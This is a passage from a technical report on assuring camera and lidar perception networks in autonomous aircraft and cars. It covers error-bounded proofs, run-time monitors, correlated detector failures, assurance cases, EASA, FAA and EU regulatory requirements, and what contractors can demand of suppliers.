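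The guarantee accounts for an object's size but not its danger. A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole in the lidar points, and a tall, thin pole can stand between the points. Lidar rows two degrees apart are 70 centimetres apart at 20 metres, enough to miss a child lying in the road. The method also needs evidence that is easier to check than to find. Lidar provides such evidence about empty space, but there is no equally simple way to check that part of a camera image contains no pedestrian. Jackson and colleagues also designed certificates for lane markings seen by a camera, but had not verified the monitors for them.

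### Assuring the model of the world

In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) propose focusing assurance on the vehicle's internal model, its running record of what is nearby and how it is moving. They divide assurance into showing that the model is accurate and showing that the vehicle acts safely on it. Existing methods suit the second part because the model consists of positions and speeds instead of pixels.

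To keep the model accurate, the system uses it to predict the next observation, then compares the prediction with what it observes. A car travelling at 14 metres per second that detects a stop sign 40 metres ahead should detect it at 38.6 metres a tenth of a second later. A small difference leads to a small correction, while a large one, which Jha and colleagues call surprise, triggers a diagnosis. Their system masks the error if the cause is a faulty reading, and revises the model if the world has changed, for example because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The same check can therefore respond to attacks, unfamiliar scenes and broken sensors, even when nobody knows in advance which will occur.

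Checking perception against the model's predictions fails when perception is consistently wrong. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) notes that the safety argument must therefore guard against systematic errors that cause no surprise. If a network never detects a certain pedestrian, it reports an empty road, the model predicts an empty road, and the next report matches that prediction. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues made the target network misclassify the sign in most video frames, so most new frames would have confirmed the mistake.

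*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better uncertainty estimates do not help if the model cannot represent the hazard, and proposes that the system check at run time whether its assumptions still hold. Bloomfield and Rushby are also cautious in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describing prediction as a possible way to build a trustworthy model, alongside guards and several layers of defence.

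### Proofs that assume a limit on the error

Engineers can also leave the network in control and prove that the vehicle tolerates errors up to a certain size. Let x be an aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres. At each step the controller receives an estimate with error e and corrects a fraction k of the estimated distance, while wind moves the aircraft by d:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k(xₜ + eₜ) + dₜ.

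Suppose the error never exceeds E and the wind never moves the aircraft by more than D in one step. If the aircraft is within B of the centreline, then after the next step it is within (1 − k)B + kE + D. That is no more than B as long as

B ≥ E + D/k.

With k = 0.2, D = 0.5 and E = 3, the aircraft never goes more than 5.5 metres off the centreline if it starts within that distance. If the pavement extends 8 metres to either side, the proof would allow errors of up to 5.5 metres. A limit on error is a much clearer requirement than "recognise the centreline", and the proof covers every sequence of errors within the limit, even if the network is wrong in the same direction all day.

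The proof assumes that the network stays within the limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls such a limit a perception contract and separates its two conditions. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whenever the errors are within the limit, and engineers can prove it. Conformance means that the real network stays within the limit. Engineers check this against data because the network and its surroundings are too complex for a proof, so the 3/n bound limits how sure they can be of conformance.

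Miao and colleagues also use these limits while the car is driving. Their software works out which true positions could have produced the current estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. They tried it in 45 simulated scenarios in which a car with learned perception had behaved unsafely. It made 33 of them safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. They think the other 12 may have failed because the learned limits did not hold, so the remaining danger probably came from relying on limits supported only by data. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for steering by camera, likewise offers a hard guarantee only "given a valid overbound" on the error.

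### What average error rates hide

When engineers can't establish a useful limit on a network's error, they can use its error rates instead. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for following taxiway centrelines. They replaced the camera and network with a table of the network's error rates on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for instance, the network judged its heading correctly 67.5% of the time. A program called a model checker combined this table with simple models of the aircraft and controller to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The method works for a network of any size, but it assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change.

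Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much depends on that assumption. When they divided the images into bright and dark ones, TaxiNet's accuracy on heading was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centreline during 40 time steps, given that it very probably starts centred and straight.

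| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

These figures come from a simplified model of an experimental system and do not predict accident rates. But the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Splitting the data by light level fixes this, but only because someone thought to do it. Pooling could also hide a difference between airports or cameras.

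The calculation also draws the error at each step independently, given the aircraft's position. In the pooled data, TaxiNet mistook a straight heading for a turn in one particular direction 30.4% of the time. Five such mistakes in a row have a probability of 0.26% if they are independent, but the probability may be close to 30% if a shadow on the taxiway causes the mistake and stays in view. A proof based on a fixed error limit does not have this problem, because it covers every sequence of errors within that limit.

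### Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian

Designers often add a second detector in case the first fails. Suppose each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 1,000,000. If they tend to miss the same people, both might miss 1 in 5,000.

| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed by both | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
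| Joint misses by a fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day | One every ten days | 20 a day |

The second detector reduces misses a thousandfold in one case and fivefold in the other, although the two look equally good when tested separately.

Two detectors that share no code or training data can still fail together, because the same people may be hard for both to see. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 200 is hard to see, perhaps because of dark clothing at night. Each detector misses one in five of these people, independently of the other, and never misses anyone else. Each then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Both miss the same pedestrian 1/200 × 1/5 × 1/5 of the time, which is 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if their overall misses were independent. Attackers can make joint failures more common, because an attack that fools one network often fools another.

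Testing can reveal strong correlation fairly quickly. By the 3/n bound, 15,000 pedestrians without a joint miss would rule out a joint-miss rate of 1 in 5,000, but confirming a rate no higher than 1 in 1,000,000 would take 3 million. The pedestrians must be representative, and a daylight-only test would leave out most of the hard cases.

A simple monitor has an advantage over a second network here. Rushby describes a theory, developed with Littlewood and others, that uses the probability that the monitor has no faults. If the main system fails in 1 situation in 1,000 and assessors are 99% sure that the monitor is free of faults, the probability that both fail is at most about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the failure rate by the 1% doubt is reasonable because a faultless monitor works in hard scenes as well as easy ones. However, the monitor's perception must also be free of faults, so nobody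 could justify the 99% for a monitor that relies on another pedestrian network.

### Mixed sensors and unfamiliar images

Different kinds of sensor should share fewer weaknesses than two cameras do, but combining them does not always help. The striped patterns of Bhupathiraju and colleagues also affected a system that combined stereo cameras with lidar. Lidar does not depend on visible stripes, so the weakness probably came from how the software combined the two sources. This one result does not show how often mixed sensors fail together. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019) that nobody knew whether diversity and layered defences were feasible for learned components.

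Other monitors try to recognise images unlike those in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* explains that a network's own confidence is a poor guide, because networks can be confidently wrong about such images. Valentin notes that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar images overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them. It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. If the training images include snow by day and dry roads by day and night, snow at night is a new combination of familiar conditions. Such detectors have a worse record against attackers, as Carlini and Wagner showed by attacking them.

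Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor that looked for patterns inside TaxiNet linked to large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images, but accuracy on position rose only from 62.39% to 65.78%, so the monitor missed about three quarters of the position errors. Accuracy on heading rose from 69.99% to 76%. The monitor still made the aircraft safer in their model, partly because the system could take another picture after a rejection. If the system gives up after three rejections in a row, it would do so 0.6% of the time, assuming the images are independent. Real successive images are very similar, so the true figure could be much higher.

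### The price of a false alarm

If a monitor checks ten images a second and raises one false alarm in 100,000 images, each car will brake for no reason about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would do so 360 times an hour, sometimes with a lorry close behind. According to Jackson and colleagues, handing control to a person is not a safe alternative, because people who have little to do stop paying attention.

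Rushby calls false alarms a "danger as well as nuisance", but thinks simple monitors would surely have prevented three fatal crashes of partly automated cars, including one that killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. A monitor that would have braked in three known cases is easy to design, but to know whether it would have saved lives overall, we would also have to count how often it braked on an empty road.

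### Putting the evidence together

None of these methods is sufficient by itself, so an applicant has to combine them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true.

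For the taxiing aircraft, the claim "the aircraft is safe" is too vague to support with evidence, so the applicant first makes it precise, for example as "when taxiing by day at the listed airports, the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centreline". A simplified safety case might then contain these claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| If position errors stay within 3 metres, the aircraft stays within 5.5 metres | Proof | The model may be wrong about steering on ice |
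| The steering software does what the proof assumes | Tests derived from requirements, and code analysis | The compiler may have introduced an error |
| Position errors stay within 3 metres | Trials with a more accurate instrument, then records from service | The trials may not have included low sun |

These claims do not yet imply the conclusion, because the proof also assumed that wind moves the aircraft by at most half a metre per step, and no claim in the table covers wind. The applicant has to add a claim about wind, supported by measurements, or forbid taxiing in strong wind.

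Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments, call the recorded reasons for doubt "defeaters". Some undercut a claim by weakening its support, as the missing low sun does. Others rebut it by giving grounds to think it false, such as a trial in which the error reached 4 metres. New evidence may answer a defeater, and the answer then becomes part of the argument.

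The conclusion is no more certain than its least certain claim. In this example that is the third claim, which rests on statistics, so the proof in the first row cannot make the aircraft safer than the position estimates allow. The proof does show the applicant which quantity to measure and how large an error matters. A good case can also justify the starting confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

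Jackson and colleagues compare such safety cases with the way engineers justify a new skyscraper. Each design is unique and nobody can test a skyscraper until it falls, so confidence comes from analysis. They concede that this approach lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, because a safety case is judged by how well it convinces experts. Those experts can calculate the load on a steel beam from well-established physics, but they have no comparable theory for how a network will respond to low sun on wet concrete. Until trials show how it responds, the applicant can restrict the claim to the hours when the sun is high.

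## What do regulators require, and what can a contractor ask of a supplier?

Aviation authorities have so far not accepted the hardest cases. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes EASA as saying that it will at first consider only learned components below assurance levels A and B, the levels for the most dangerous failures. An applicant therefore cannot yet propose a network whose failure alone would be catastrophic, so the target of one failure per billion hours does not yet apply to learned components. The runway detector that Durand and colleagues placed at level C would be eligible.

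### EASA's objectives

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the evidence an applicant should provide. EASA published it in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. It covers networks that assist a person or share a task with one, but not networks that keep learning in service. EASA does not call the guidance definitive, but can already apply it to individual projects. Most objectives have an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's current idea of how an applicant could meet them. The table shows the objectives most relevant to this report. In the table, "generalisation" means how well results on known data carry over to new data.

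| Objective | What the applicant should do | Means that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Statistical learning theory, or a large separate test set |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Study the effect of changed training data, wrong labels or different starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained network in all its operating conditions | Test cases with disturbances such as sensor noise |
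| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions | Test cases with snow or fog, unfamiliar inputs and "adversarial" cases; formal methods are "promising" |
| LM-14 | Verify the generalisation bounds on the test set | Records showing that the bounds held |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the network for the aircraft has not harmed its properties | Specific methods, such as formal methods, which EASA expects to be necessary |

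EASA calls a network stable if it copes with ordinary fluctuations in its input, and robust if it still works in adverse conditions. Attacks come under robustness, but EASA's "adversarial" cases go beyond adversarial examples to include any test that no requirement calls for and that might disrupt the network's expected behaviour.

EASA does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a pass mark. The applicant chooses the measures and the acceptable levels. For stability, the disturbances should represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may operate. An applicant could therefore meet LM-12 by testing with realistic sensor noise, which almost never reveals the errors that a directed search finds in seconds. The adversarial cases in LM-13 have to expose those errors, and how well they do so depends on the attack used to generate them.

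A later objective, IMP-10, calls for robustness tests on the version of the network that runs on the aircraft. EASA also leaves these cases out here, suggesting tests with bad weather and unfamiliar inputs. Rounding during conversion can make this version behave differently from the original, so an applicant would do well to repeat the attacks on it.

EASA also asks applicants to evaluate performance for every pair of operating conditions. Suppose ten conditions, such as weather and time of day, can each take four values. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions and 16 combinations of values for each, so the tests must cover 720 pairs of values. Covering every combination of all ten conditions would take 4¹⁰ tests, or more than a million. Testing pairs is much more practical, but a test set can include snow at night, snow on a sloping runway and a sloping runway at night without including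 all three together.

### What a generalisation bound would take

LM-04 asks for a limit on the gap between the error rate that engineers measure during development and the one they can expect in service. EASA gives a classic result from learning theory as an example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below

√[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns that type of network could fit. The bound holds for any network of the type, however training chose its weights, so it has to allow for the worst.

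If d is one million and there are a million training images, the bound is about 0.83, so a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong 83% of the time. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

Instead, it offers a bound that comes from a separate test set and doesn't depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. This is ordinary statistical evidence with the usual assumptions, and it requires that engineers haven't used the test images to improve the network. EASA warns that if a network fails and engineers retrain it, they may need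 a new test set.

### Where EASA expects proofs

EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but notes that research has so far limited them to "local evaluations", such as robustness certificates. It also suggests using the same tools to search for adversarial inputs, which engineers can then add to the training data. A verifier used this way searches for attacks very thoroughly, but the resulting evidence is still a test result.

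Its expectations are higher for IMP-06. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to a format that suits the aircraft's hardware. If f is the trained network and f′ the converted one, a property they could try to prove is

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ τ for every input x in a stated set,

where τ is the largest difference they can tolerate. Nobody has to define a runway to write this down, because the trained network is the standard of comparison. The proof would not show that either version recognises runways, and the verifier has to handle two networks at once, so size remains an obstacle.

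EASA also explored formal methods with Collins Aerospace, a maker of avionics, in a project that reported in 2023. They studied a network that estimates a bearing's remaining useful life from measurements of its condition. Engineers can specify that a small disturbance in the measurements should not change the estimate much, and that the estimate should fall as the signs of damage grow. The two organisations concluded that formal methods could support several of EASA's learning objectives. The 2026 competition showed that verifiers already work well on networks for this task. These results are encouraging for networks with measured inputs, but a bearing monitor avoids the problem of specifying what an image shows.

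### Rules still in draft

The concept paper is guidance, which EASA is now turning into regulation. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is meant to suit all parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, names Issue 02 as its basis, so the objectives in the table are a good guide to the coming regulation.

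In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Companies would have to monitor systems in service, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. A second proposal would connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026. EASA (2026) did not include it in a list of its recent work for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators.

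The list did include a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may operate without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

Industry's own standard is late as well. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, which could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to a presentation to the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the supporting information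 and use cases.

The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the standard adds a layer of machine-learning activities between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers would define requirements, manage the data, train and verify the network, then show that it performs as well on the real computer.

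### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started from individual products instead of general guidance. An applicant with a new technology negotiates an "issue paper", which records what evidence the FAA will accept for that project. Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, and supplied test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA approved the resulting method.

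This shows that existing procedures can accommodate a learned component, but the component was an easy case. It had assurance level D, its output was only advisory, and it replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computation. Engineers could compare the network's outputs with that algorithm's, which is impossible for a network that detects runways in camera images.

The FAA also doubts whether ED-324 asks for the right evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers work, and wants more evaluation of the finished product. In meetings with industry, it has listed six characteristics for which an applicant should set requirements and supply evidence:

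- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the network behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the output
- the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Most of these call for statistics. Sensitivity is the closest to robustness. An applicant could address it by disturbing a sample of inputs, which gives a typical sensitivity, or by proving a bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, which limits the sensitivity for every input. The FAA decides project by project, so applicants can offer such a proof, but there is no general rule for how much it would count.

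The FAA's criticism is partly right. A company can document every step of its data collection and still produce a network that mistakes taxiways for runways. But an assessor can't learn from tests of the finished network whether the training images came from only three airports. Documentation and testing cover different errors, and a contractor who wants to sell in both markets will probably have to produce both. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concedes that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

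### Cars: scenarios, audits and surveillance

European authorities approve a driverless vehicle's driving system as a whole. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the manufacturer describes the operating conditions and explains why the system is safe in them. The authority audits this explanation and the manufacturer's safety management, and tests the vehicle in set scenarios on a track and on the road. The manufacturer can also use simulation if it shows the results are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, similarly combines an audit with track and road tests.

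The European regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for the whole system. At 20 mph, this is roughly half the American road death rate that RAND used. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate it, or 600 million miles at that speed. Waymo's entire fleet would take almost three years to drive that far at its mid-2026 pace. Nobody can do this before approval, so the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's argument, a limited number of tests and the system's record after approval.

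A scenario test can show that a car stops for a dummy pedestrian at dusk, but not how it would have responded to a slightly different image, and the regulation does not require a proof about the network. Manufacturers can turn to voluntary standards for that level of detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its data, testing and monitoring in service. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the autonomous product and lets the manufacturer choose the technology and the evidence. Both standards allow formal verification where it supports a claim, but don't require it.

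### What the AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. One requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The other requires their makers to take technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of manipulation, and it names adversarial examples as one of them.

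The article gives no distance measure, budget or acceptable success rate. A maker could add a detector for altered images and cite it as a measure, although researchers have broken many such detectors. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* covers cybersecurity for high-risk AI and includes adversarial examples, but its published scope largely repeats the Act's list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, acknowledges that delays in preparing standards have made compliance harder than expected.

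That amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements. Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the 2028 date applies to products in Section A of the Act's first annex, while civil aviation and road vehicles are in Section B. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* is therefore misleading when it gives aviation equipment as an example of a product covered by the 2028 date.

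Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, because lawmakers wanted to avoid giving aircraft and cars a second approval system. Instead, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for these sectors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment extends this duty to further parts of aviation law without interfering with existing authorities and procedures. Article 15 will reach a runway detector through EASA's proposals. "Taken into account" is a weak phrase, and the result depends on what EASA and the Commission put into the final text.

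The amendment moved machinery to Section B too, so the requirements for a factory robot that detects people with a camera will be in machinery law, which the Commission must extend by 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". It covers an AI system that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes one intended solely for convenience or user assistance. The supplier's stated purpose for a network therefore has legal consequences, and a contractor should check that it matches the real use.

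### Defence

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces set their own conditions. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for rigorous verification, and for realistic tests showing that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Such tests are more relevant to adversarial examples than tests with fog or sensor noise, since an opponent has good reason to paint a pattern on a vehicle. The directive also calls for new tests after software changes to show that safety features still work, but it does not require proofs about networks.

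The European Defence Agency suggests measuring a system's performance on familiar data, on slightly different data and under adversarial changes. Its list of trustworthiness properties also includes how well the system recognises unfamiliar data and how well it estimates its own confidence. A buyer could copy this list into a tender almost unchanged, but would still have to add numerical requirements.

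### Which rules call for proofs

| Rules | Status | Role of proofs about the network |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, conversion for the aircraft (IMP-06) | Guidance | Expected to be necessary |
| EASA, robustness (LM-13) | Guidance | Permitted and encouraged |
| FAA issue papers | Agreed for each project | Permitted if the FAA accepts them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Permitted as part of the safety argument |
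| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | EU law | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Reaches aircraft and cars indirectly | Not mentioned |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Department policy | Not required |

None of these rules requires a robustness proof to approve a perception network, but a single accuracy figure isn't enough either. EASA, the FAA and the European vehicle rules all call for evidence of how the system will behave in its stated operating conditions, and EASA also calls for tests meant to make it fail.

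General standards address proofs more explicitly. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. The draft of its companion, ISO/IEC 24029-3, presents statistical methods as complementary to formal ones. Another draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers the verification of AI systems in general and includes theorem proving and model checking. A contractor can refer to these standards even where no authority requires them.

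### What to put in the contract

A contractor who buys a network has to satisfy the authority with evidence that only the supplier may have. A claim of 99% accuracy is weak evidence because it doesn't show which conditions cause the errors. If 2% of the test images show low sun, a network that gets half of those wrong and everything else right scores 99%. A network with the same number of errors spread evenly over all conditions gets the same score. The score also doesn't measure how either network responds to an attack.

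Under EASA's guidance, a contractor that buys a ready-made network can rely on the supplier's documents for objectives concerning training, such as the generalisation bounds. If the documents are insufficient, the contractor has to meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the training data. The contractor should therefore see the documents before signing.

Under the guidance, LM-13 no longer applies to the contractor if the supplier delivers a finished software library that it has already verified on a particular computer. The robustness objective that still applies, IMP-10, does not include adversarial cases in its suggested tests. A contractor who wants the finished library tested against adversarial attacks has to ask for this in the contract.

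| Subject | What the contract can require |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A written operational design domain, including uses that the supplier rules out |
| Data | The origin of the images, how people labelled them and every later processing step |
| Ordinary performance | Error rates for each operating condition, with the number of independent trials |
| Attacks | The distance measure, the budget, the attacks and the highest acceptable success rate |
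| Proofs | The exact property, the set of inputs, the number format and the cases that remain unsettled |
| Changes | Notice before any change to the network or to the software that prepares its images |
| Incidents | Version numbers, saved images and reports of similar failures elsewhere |

The contractor should collect its own test images and keep them from the supplier, because a supplier who has seen the test can tune the network to pass, even without meaning to. EASA expects a buyer to prepare a test set anyway, and wants it to share no images with the training data.

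Performance requirements are easier to enforce when they concern a quantity that affects how the vehicle behaves. For the taxiing aircraft, a contract could require position errors to stay within 3 metres by day at the listed airports, because the proof about steering depends on that limit. The contract should also specify how much evidence is needed, for example 300,000 independent trials without a violation if the allowed failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Levy and Perl propose that an authority publish its acceptable failure rate in advance, and a contractor can do the same for its suppliers.

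For attack tests, the contract should fix the attack budget and the number of images, and set the pass mark with a margin for sampling error, as the PROSAC test does. It should also let independent attackers design new attacks for the network being tested.

A supplier may refuse to share its network's weights for attacks and proofs, because anyone who has them can copy the product. As a compromise, the supplier can give them to an independent laboratory that signs a confidentiality agreement, runs the attacks and verifiers, and reports the results. The laboratory can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file, so the contractor can check that it received the network the laboratory tested.

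Letting the supplier run the verifier and send only the results is weaker. Without the network, the contractor can't check even a proof that a simple program could verify, because the program has to compare each step with the weights. Murray's false certificates are another reason not to rely on the supplier alone. If the supplier won't allow any outside access, the contractor can still test the network by querying it, use randomized smoothing, or add a run-time monitor that doesn't depend on the network.

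A supplier's notice of changes has to cover more than retraining. Under EASA's guidance, a company that takes an approved network to a new airport needs new data and has to repeat most of the checks on the trained network. If it only moves the network to a different processor, it can keep most of those results but has to verify the converted version again. A supplier might not think to mention a new camera setting or a different image compressor, but Ford and colleagues found that compression alone can cause many errors.

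The supplier needs the contractor to send the images on which its network failed, and the contractor needs the supplier to report failures at other customers who run the same network. EASA advises authorities to ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The contractor can answer only if the vehicle records the network's inputs. If the log contains only "no obstacle detected", an investigator cannot tell whether the cause was an attack, low sun or an empty road.
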